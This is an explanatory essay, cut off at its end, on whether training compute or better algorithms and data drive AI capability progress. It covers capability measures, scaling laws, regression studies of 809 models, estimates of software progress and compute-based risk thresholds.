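# Compute, throughput and the other drivers of progress toward dangerous AI capabilities

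## What AI progress is made of, and what it means to explain it

AI progress is the growth over time in what AI systems can do, such as solve mathematical problems, write software or break into computer networks. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. Many forecasters treat that growth as the cause of the progress and extrapolate it to predict when AI will become dangerous. Other researchers attribute more of the progress to better algorithms and data, newer training methods, or AI systems that now do part of the research. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a surprising amount comes from people using "compute" and "explain" in different senses.

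### Where the computation goes

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts by training on examples. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one. During pretraining, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process text and other data for weeks or months to produce a base model that can predict what comes next in a text. Post-training then refines the base model, largely through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Using the trained model is called inference.

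Researchers measure computation in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Training compute is the total used to train one model. R&D compute is what a developer uses for research, mostly for experiments that test ideas before a full-sized training run. Inference compute is what the finished model uses to answer or act. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use a lot of it.

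Training compute gets most of the attention, but the final training runs behind released models account for a small part of what developers spend on compute. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on compute for research and training, and $1.8 billion on inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share of the $5 billion that went to final training runs at only 9.6%. The shares were 12.3% and 22.6% at Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest of the money went mainly to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, though three companies are a small sample.

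Throughput is the amount of work done per unit of time, and the kind of work depends on the activity. For a training run, it is operations per second, which equals the number of chips times their peak speed times the fraction of that peak the run achieves. If 100,000 chips can each do 10^15 FLOP per second and run at 30% of that, together they deliver 3 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP over 100 days. For research, the useful measure is experiments finished per month. If the same chips stayed equally busy, they could finish about 2,600 experiments of 10^23 FLOP each in those 100 days. They would actually be less busy because, as Denain and Wu point out, research loses time to failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. At half the utilisation, they would finish about 1,300 experiments for the same bill. For inference, throughput is the number of tokens (fragments of words)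 processed per second across every running copy of a model.

### Three yardsticks for capability

Capability has no natural unit, so the dispute relies on three substitutes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in the one-line description on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks, and most become too easy within months or a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out how to join them up. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

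score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores respond to the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, a computer can fit all the values at once, here from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and so compare models that never took the same test. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, and the published index uses a different scale from the paper's. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version, which according to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

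A single score per model hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that uses images. The index also ignores price and speed, and it depends on which benchmarks it includes. Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks, while progress in mathematics drives more of Epoch's index. Two capability indices can therefore differ on whether progress has sped up, even if neither contains an error.

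Time horizon is appealing because it expresses AI capability in a familiar unit, time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines it as the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve of success against task length. The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. The AI usually finishes much faster than the human. Results vary among tasks near the horizon, so it is not a sharp cutoff. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

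METR's time-horizon tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight. The estimates also have wide error bars. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable on its current tasks. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research had become harder to measure.

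Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict the logarithm of time horizon well (R² = 0.85). But developers can train directly on any task that a computer can grade, so both measures may overstate progress in the same way at the same time. Their agreement is therefore weaker corroboration than it looks.

Pretraining loss measures, without using benchmarks, how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter, the loss on that token is ln 4, about 1.39. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over a large text, and lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, that most of a model's intelligence comes from this process, and that developers should adopt loss as a common measure. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief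 scientist, and the essay published the company's own record.

Loss leaves out everything after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses that it does not depend on RL at all. Loss therefore misses the gap between two OpenAI models that Lorica (2026) picks out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*: GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss is also hard to compare across companies because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it changes with the data and with how a model cuts text into tokens.

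### Effective compute

Developers can also get a better model from the same number of operations. Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether it comes from algorithms or from data. To put it on the same footing as hardware, researchers multiply the two:

E = A × T

Here T is training compute, A is software efficiency, and E is effective compute, the amount that would have been needed to reach the same performance without the gains in efficiency. If training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 15×. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which lets us give each factor a share of the growth: ln 15 = ln 5 + ln 3, or 2.71 = 1.61 + 1.10. On a log scale, training compute accounts for ln 5 / ln 15, or about 59% of the growth, and software for 41%.

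The logarithm comes from an empirical finding by Ho and colleagues that capability rises roughly linearly with the log of training compute. They write this as C = k ln T + b, where b stands for the quality of the algorithms. This is the same as C = k ln(A × T), with A equal to e^(b/k). Doubling effective compute, A × T, therefore adds a fixed amount of capability, whether the doubling comes from better algorithms or more training compute. The equation also assumes that an efficiency gain is worth the same at every scale, which Ho and colleagues say they lacked the data to test.

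The 59% is a rough figure because it depends on the assumed rate of software progress. Replacing the 3× a year in the example above with Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 6× lowers compute's share to 47%. Their full range of estimates runs from 1× a year, which would make compute's share 100%, to 50×, which would make it 29%. Compute's share also combines cheaper chips with higher spending. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), multiplies annual gains of 1.5× from cheaper computation, 2.5× from rising investment and 3× from algorithms to get 11.25×, which it rounds down to 10×. In logs, chips account for 17% of that growth, investment for 38% and algorithms for 45%, so most of compute's contribution comes from higher spending.

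### Four meanings of "explain"

Even an exact share would answer only one of four questions that people put in nearly the same words.

Models in a family such as Meta's LLaMA 2 share the same algorithms and data, so when they are compared at a single point in time, training compute explains almost entirely why one is better than another. This comparison doesn't explain why LLaMA 2 differs from earlier models.

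Growth over time is what the 59% describes. It divides up the whole rise in effective compute between two dates.

An input that grows steadily at 5× a year, as training compute has, can account for most of a rise in capability but can't explain why the rise sped up. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the best ECI score rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If capability had tracked the log of effective compute throughout, and training compute had kept growing 5× a year, software progress would have had to jump from 3× a year to about 110×. It is more likely that effective compute leaves something out, and inference compute is an obvious candidate. Epoch AI points out that more inference compute, heavier use of RL and models that produce reasoning tokens all arrived within the same few months, so the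 timing of the acceleration doesn't show which of them caused it.

The remaining question is which inputs progress would stop without. All training would stop without electricity, but electricity doesn't explain why o3 beats GPT-4o. Ho and colleagues calculate that if training compute were frozen, better algorithms alone would still add about 0.3 of their capability units a year (the range is 0.1 to 0.5), compared with the frontier's actual 0.55. That calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving, which they might not, since Epoch AI observes that testing whether an algorithm works at scale itself takes a lot of compute. If freezing all compute cut software progress from 3× a year to, hypothetically, 1.5×, effective compute would grow 1.5× a year instead of 15×. Growth would fall by 85% on the log scale, even though compute's share of it was 59%. Much of the dispute is about how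 far software progress would actually slow.

### Why the historical record settles so little

The natural way to separate causes is to find cases where one input grew and the others did not, but there are few such cases in AI. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, each year the cost of training runs rises 3.5×, chip performance per dollar 1.49×, and the computing power of chips sold per quarter 2.5×. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Genewein and colleagues describe the number of researchers as historically unprecedented, and ideas accumulated over the same period.

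When inputs rise together, many explanations of progress fit equally well. Ho and colleagues' frontier gained 0.55 units a year. With training compute growing 5× a year, any combination of k and yearly gain in b reproduces that trend if k × ln 5 plus the gain in b equals 0.55. The frontier's trend line alone can't show whether k is 0.34, which would attribute all of the gain to compute, or zero, which would attribute none of it to compute.

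To avoid this problem, Ho and colleagues estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe. They had enough data for only three families, all versions of LLaMA with four models each. Two imply software progress of 4× and 5× a year, and the third implies 20×, for reasons they could not identify. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) instead ran an experiment, training new models with combinations of old and new recipes and datasets. This separates the causes cleanly, but only in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, which is far smaller than frontier training runs.

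Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scored 0.56 units higher on Ho and colleagues' scale, about a year's worth of frontier progress. So at least one step in AI progress did not require a bigger final training run, though this comparison does not show whether OpenAI could have taken that step without more compute for R&D and inference.

### Risk thresholds

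A risk threshold is a level of capability, compute or acceleration at which a developer or a law requires new safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models improve.

A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as carrying out a cyberattack on a defended network without human help. Every driver of progress helps models reach it, including RL and the inference compute that users use after release. The date when a model crosses the threshold therefore depends on total progress, and a forecaster who tracks only training runs can miss it.

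Compute thresholds are easier to check, because a developer can calculate the size of a run before starting it. The European Union's AI Act set one at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. But as software improves, models trained with less compute than the threshold can reach the same capabilities. If software efficiency grows 3× a year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP now will take about 3.7 × 10^23 in three years. At 6× a year, it will take about 4.6 × 10^22.

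According to Kaplan's summary, Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A loss limit would account for better pretraining algorithms and data, which a compute limit does not. But a loss limit would not cover RL, and Lorica reports that Anthropic worries developers would respond by putting more effort into RL.

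An acceleration threshold is crossed when progress reaches a set speed, such as double the usual pace. Anthropic has adopted one for AI speeding up AI development. A change in the rate of growth is hard to establish quickly. Ho and colleagues tested a detector on simulated capability scores. With moderate noise, it detected a true doubling of the pace within two or three months, but when the simulation contained no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average.

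## The case that training compute sets the pace

People who hold that training compute sets the pace accept that better algorithms and data help. But they argue that each new best model beats the last mainly because its training run was larger, while other improvements mostly let developers match old results more cheaply. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) offers the most direct statistical support, attributing 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute.

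### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into training it. The simplest version is

L = F + γT^(−θ)

where L is loss and T is training compute. F is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Researchers estimate γ and θ by training a series of models of different sizes. Suppose θ is 0.05. Ten times the compute then cuts the second term by 11%, another tenfold increase cuts the remainder by 11% again, and halving the term takes about a million times the compute. So steady progress requires compute to grow exponentially, as it has.

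Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, established this pattern for language models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then separated the two things that compute pays for:

L = F + γ₁N^(−θ₁) + γ₂D^(−θ₂)

Here N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Training compute, T, is roughly 6ND, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and four more to work out the adjustments. With T fixed, a larger model means less training text. If the two exponents are equal, loss is lowest when N and D increase at the same rate, so 100 times the compute should go into a model ten times larger and ten times as much text. Under that rule, loss is again a power law in T alone, with an exponent half as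 large. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been building models too large for the text they trained them on.

Mertens and colleagues relate loss to benchmark scores using a finding by Ruan and colleagues (2024) that the log-odds of a score rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. The log-odds of a score y are ln(y/(1 − y)), which is 0 at 50%, about 1 at 73% and about 2 at 88%.

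This relationship has held in at least one informal test at large scale. Meta released eight Llama 3 models within eight months, too short a time for software to improve much. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses them to predict how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, given ten times the pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the prediction.

### How compute became the default for forecasting

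*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) made this argument before the equations were published. It drew on 70 years of AI research, in which general methods that use computation had ended up far ahead. Researchers tend to assume that their computing power will stay the same, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available over slightly longer than a typical project. The essay gave no rate of improvement. Forecasters could extrapolate from its historical observation once the 2020 and 2022 papers supplied one.

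Compute is also easier to count than ideas. Epoch AI calculated in 2022 that the training compute of notable models had grown about 4× a year since 2010, and in 2024 it recommended 4–5× a year as a baseline for forecasting future growth. Its current figure for frontier language models is 5× a year, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, which compounds to about 10,000× since 2020. This is consistent with the growth in spending, since training costs rise 3.5× a year and compute per dollar rises 1.49× a year, which together give about 5.2× more compute each year. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so forecasters can see some future compute while it is still under construction.

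Sales of AI computing power are growing more slowly than training compute. They have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Training runs can outgrow the supply of chips only while developers train for longer or use a larger share of the chips. Runs may stop getting longer around 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as everyone else unless the industry more than doubles its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion.

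The view that training compute sets the pace can be tested. If compute were the only driver and its growth fell from 5× a year to 2.5×, capability would rise 43% more slowly, because capability follows the logarithm of compute. Someone who also credits algorithms and data would expect a smaller slowdown.

### Evidence from 809 models

Mertens and colleagues assembled data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure of capability is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, with scores corrected for guessing. Most of the models have downloadable weights and come from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. The researchers collected the amount of training text by hand and calculated compute as 6ND. They then fitted the equation

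log-odds of score = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures progress shared by the whole field, and the developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to each model. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a model from 50% to about 69%.

Compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among ten major developers. Shared progress explains between 3% and 10%, depending on the sample. Almost half of the variation in the full sample is specific to individual models.

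The researchers convert the other effects into equivalent amounts of compute. The final period's effect is 0.69 log-odds, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5, so matching a late-2024 model in early 2023 would have taken about 7.5 times as much compute. Microsoft gets about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, and DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much. Differences within a single company are nearly as large. After adjusting for developer and date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

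At the frontier, compute matters much more. The best model in the study's first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance to compute and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which is where the headline figure comes from. GPT-4.5's score is 2.5 log-odds higher than Llama 2's. Compute grew by a factor of 10^3.7, or about 5,000, and at 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase, that growth added 2.9, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3. The remaining −1.3 means that GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently, by its developer's standards, than Llama 2 did.

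The result reverses away from the frontier. Between early 2023 and the end of the data, the compute that a major developer needed to score 15% fell about 50-fold, with shared progress and company advantages contributing about equally. When small developers are included, the fall is nearly 8,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues conclude that better technique mainly lets smaller models match existing capabilities. They also conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without superior access to compute, and that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute growth slows.

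Many estimates of software progress wrongly assume that every developer has equally good software at any given moment, and the developer effects in this design remove part of that problem. The slope on compute also shows no statistically significant change over the period. On a separate mathematics benchmark, compute's estimated share at the frontier is about three quarters.

### Does it explain growth over time?

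The regression estimates how much better a model with more compute tends to be than another model from the same period and developer. Explaining improvement over time requires multiplying that slope by the growth in compute, which depends heavily on the choice of endpoints. Compute grew by a factor of 5,000 in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, or about 200× a year, whereas Epoch AI's trend for frontier models is 5× a year.

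Part of the discrepancy arises because Llama 2 70B was never a frontier model. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier, and Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 26 times Llama 2's. Comparing Llama 2 with GPT-4.5 therefore counts Meta's distance behind OpenAI as progress. If compute had grown 5× a year, it would have increased about 13-fold in the 19 months between the two releases and added 0.9 log-odds, against 0.7 from shared progress. Compute would then account for about 56% of the two combined, which is close to the 59% in the earlier example of effective compute and far below 88%.

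The compute figure for GPT-4.5, the other endpoint, is no more certain. OpenAI has not published it, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which implies 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Ten times GPT-4's compute would be 2.1 × 10^26. Epoch AI lists 6.4 × 10^25, about one-sixtieth of the study's figure, and marks it as low-precision. The result also depends on the slope, which Mertens and colleagues estimate at 0.47 instead of 0.79 among the larger half of the major developers' models. At the lower slope, each tenfold increase in compute predicts less improvement. The table shows how much of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 compute would account for under each combination of these estimates, with everything else in the regression unchanged.

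| GPT-4.5's training compute | Slope of 0.79 | Slope of 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 115% | 68% |
| 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 75% | 45% |
| 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 59% | 35% |

Compute is still a large contributor in every cell, but whether it dominates depends on a number that only OpenAI knows.

Mertens and colleagues anticipated this worry and repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates. The best late model is then DeepSeek-V3, at 10^25.8 FLOP, and compute still contributes the most, at 1.5 log-odds of the roughly 1.8 total improvement implied by the two models' scores. But 10^25.8 is what 6ND gives if N includes all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters. The model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters (here 37 billion) for each token. Counting just those gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and compute's contribution falls to roughly 0.5 of the 1.8.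 The robustness check counted the saving from a better design as compute, so it doesn't support the headline figure and probably understates DeepSeek's efficiency.

Better estimates of training compute would help, but estimates for closed models can be circular. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores, using the relationship between the two in models whose compute is known. In tests, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method can also overestimate compute for models that were trained efficiently. DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 4.6 × 10^24. Using such estimates to explain benchmark scores would make compute appear to explain them very well, because the estimates were derived from those scores.

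The study also leaves out reasoning models because its measure of compute excludes what they use while answering. Mertens and colleagues report that frontier progress depends less on scale when the ten excluded models are added, though scale remains the largest factor. Their data end in March 2025, just as reasoning models were coming to dominate the frontier. Some of the effect the study attributes to compute may also be due to techniques that help only in large training runs.

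### Better models without much bigger runs

Progress since GPT-4 challenges this case more directly. Anson Ho of Epoch AI observed in 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was the more likely explanation. The slow growth in compute began earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Growth of 5× a year would have produced about a 56-fold increase over that period.

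Both facts can be true because the 5× trend follows the largest training runs, and the largest runs did not always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating competitors' best models. GPT-4.5 fitted the scaling trend but disappointed. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. A forecaster who extrapolated from the largest runs would have predicted compute correctly but missed where the improvement was coming from.

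Defenders of the compute view can reply that we should count more than the final training run. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. These are good reasons to think that compute mattered, but they support a claim about compute more broadly, not about the final training run. Scaling laws relate a training run's compute to the resulting model's loss, so we can't use them to estimate how much doubling the number of experiments would help.

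Another defence is that the lull in training compute is temporary. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New techniques then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, while adding only about 2% to the total. If post-training compute grows tenfold every four months, as in one estimate cited by Epoch AI, it rises from 1% of pretraining compute to parity in eight months, and further growth then requires larger training runs. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

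Some later models fit this account. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that the first models that were both notably larger than GPT-4 and trained with all the current techniques appeared only in late 2025, probably starting with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Then in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which improved on its predecessor by about as much in two months as earlier models had in six. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that training it took around 10^27 FLOP, roughly where the long-run trend would put a frontier model by then. Anthropic, however, attributes the gains it can identify to human research. The return to trend is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it. Greenblatt inferred his figure from Anthropic's overall supply of compute, and the largest run in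 Epoch AI's 2026 summary of its data was still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Perhaps the best reply is that only developers who spend heavily on compute reach new capabilities first. Models trained with little compute often depend on models trained with much more. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. But Epoch AI points out that distillation lets developers reach existing capabilities with less compute, not reach new ones. For example, the 50-fold compute saving that Mertens and colleagues found below the frontier has Minitron 4B as its endpoint. Nvidia made that model by cutting down a model of 15 billion parameters and distilling the original into what was left, and the study's compute figure for Minitron 4B is far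 too small to include training the original. Ideas spread in a similar way. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers released their own.

This reply explains why small developers lag, but it explains less well which large developer leads or when the frontier moves. Epoch AI estimated the computing power of five developers at the end of 2025. xAI, now part of SpaceX, probably had the least, yet it had carried out the largest known training run. A few months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it probably had about a third less computing power than OpenAI. OpenAI was a large spender when it released o1, but o1 stood out because of a new training method that at first added little to compute costs.

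## The case for better algorithms and data

The competing case is that changes in method and data, like the one behind o1, contribute at least as much to capability as larger training runs. It rests on estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a given result falls. These range from about 3× to 60× a year, and much of the spread comes from differences in researchers' methods.

### Two ways to measure software progress

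The simplest method fixes a level of capability and follows the cheapest models that reach it. A researcher picks a score, finds each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier one, and fits a line through them. With only two models, the yearly rate is

(T₁ / T₂)^(1/t)

where T₁ and T₂ are the training compute of the earlier and later models and t is the number of years between them. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, tried this on two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute to train, and scored higher. A tenfold saving in that time compounds to about 40× a year. But the newer model costs more to run, because it uses many more tokens in its answers. Some of the saving in training compute came back as inference compute.

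Researchers can also compare models trained with the same compute and measure how much better the later one is. Anson Ho did this in a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, comparing GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two took about the same compute to train, but the newer one scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Ho used the scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models to estimate how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement with unchanged software, and arrived at 2–5× more compute each year. Over five years, that compounds to between 32-fold and about 3,100-fold.

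The alternative is to fit an equation to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the scaling law for parameters (N) and training text (D) and gave each a quality factor, q, that grows exponentially with the calendar date:

L = F + γ₁(N × q_N)^(−θ₁) + γ₂(D × q_D)^(−θ₂)

A model released a year later then performs as though it had more parameters and more training text than it does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarizes data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). That is a 2.7× reduction a year, usually rounded to 3×.

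Ho and colleagues later replaced loss with their capability scores, using the equation C = k ln T + b, where C is the capability score, T is training compute and b is the contribution of software. Within model families that share a recipe, k averages 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. Increasing ln T by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 would have had the same effect, so each year of software progress was equivalent to multiplying training compute by e^1.77, or about 6, which is their central estimate.

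The estimated rate is very sensitive to k, because k is the divisor inside an exponential. The LLaMA 3.1 family has a slope of k = 0.12, which implies a rate of 20× a year. Estimating k from all models together gives 0.22 and a rate of 2.7×, but this probably attributes some of software's contribution to compute, since later models tend to have more of both. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gives 20×. Fitting lines at fixed capability levels gives rates from 2× to 400×, with a median of 10×. All of these estimates come from the same research team and largely the same data.

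| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%, with updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability at the frontier, mostly pretraining | 6× | 1–50× (across model families) |
| Scher, measured | Catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or about 60× (weighted average) | 2× to 30,000× across capability levels |
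| Scher, forecast | Catch-up over the following year | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Anson Ho, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

The 3× figure is best treated as a historical estimate, because its data end before reasoning models existed. The estimates are also less independent than they look. Anson Ho is the lead author of both papers and also gave the best guess, and Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI, where Ho works.

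### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between the 3× and 60× estimates comes from measuring different things. Catch-up progress lowers the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has, while frontier progress raises the best capability any model has reached. Scher makes clear that a trend line through models that need less and less compute measures catch-up. Catch-up can be faster because followers can learn from the leaders' models and ideas.

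Software's contribution to frontier progress is harder to measure because we would need to know how well the software of 2020 would have performed with the compute of 2025, and nobody ran that experiment. The distinction between frontier progress and catch-up matters for risk forecasts because the date when a first developer reaches a dangerous capability depends on frontier progress, while the number of others who can afford to follow a year later depends on catch-up. Using Scher's 20× to forecast the first date would probably make the forecast far too early.

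Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models to try to get closer to the frontier. Scher objects that developers will keep using existing models to train new ones, so an estimate of catch-up should include distilled models. The choice made little difference to Ho and colleagues' result, which fell from 6× to 5× when they included those models.

A few inefficient models can also distort the lines. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to score 45 on a capability index from the company Artificial Analysis. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with, by Epoch AI's estimate, much less compute. The gap was large because xAI had used a lot of compute, not because Anthropic had discovered all of that saving in a week. Yet the line for that level implies progress of 30,000× a year. In a similar example from Anson Ho, GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 a month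 later with a fifth of the compute. Repeated every month, that would be a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, a year.

Scher responded to this criticism by removing Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both of which have a reputation for inefficiency. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, while the median stayed at 16×. The median is therefore the safer of the two figures, though it also varies with the compute estimates included, from 13× with only the most reliable to 70× with all of them. The critic still forecast that the compute needed for one particular score would fall about 13-fold over the next year.

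Post-training biases some of the estimates downward and others upward. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues left it out, so their 3× probably understates how fast models have improved overall. More recent estimates include the benefits of post-training but usually leave out its compute, which makes software look more efficient than it is. Scher believes the omission is harmless because post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining in most of the models. Grok 4 is an exception, and such exceptions matter more as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. Anson Ho's guess of 10× is meant to cover all training compute, but there is too little public data to check it.

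Developers may also tune models to the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested for this by scoring the same models separately on benchmarks that leading developers report and on benchmarks they don't. Models scored only 0.12 capability units higher on the reported ones, a difference that chance could explain. At their value of k, 0.12 units corresponds to about a doubling of compute. That would be a one-off exaggeration, small compared with several years of growth at 6×. The test would not detect tuning that also helps on similar, unreported benchmarks.

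*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises the objection that could change the numbers most. The 2024 estimate treats all developers' software as equally good on any given date, but developers choose how large a run to attempt after seeing how well their own methods work. If the developers with the best methods also use the most training text, the regression attributes to the text some gains that came from the methods, and so understates software progress. If they instead use less text because good methods let them compete with a smaller run, the regression overstates it. In Whitfill's simulations, where software improved by 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between the amount of text and software quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

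Whitfill also gives a rough estimate of the actual error. The estimated rate of progress is the effect of a year passing divided by the effect of more training text. Experiments that keep the software fixed put the effect of text at about 0.37, but the 2024 regression put it at about 0.04. Dividing by a number nine times too small makes the growth rate nine times too large. If this applied to the whole 3× figure, true progress would be only about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two results could differ for many other reasons. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy to the scale of the models in their data.

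I don't expect the true figure to be that low, because two other studies avoid part of the problem and still find much faster progress.

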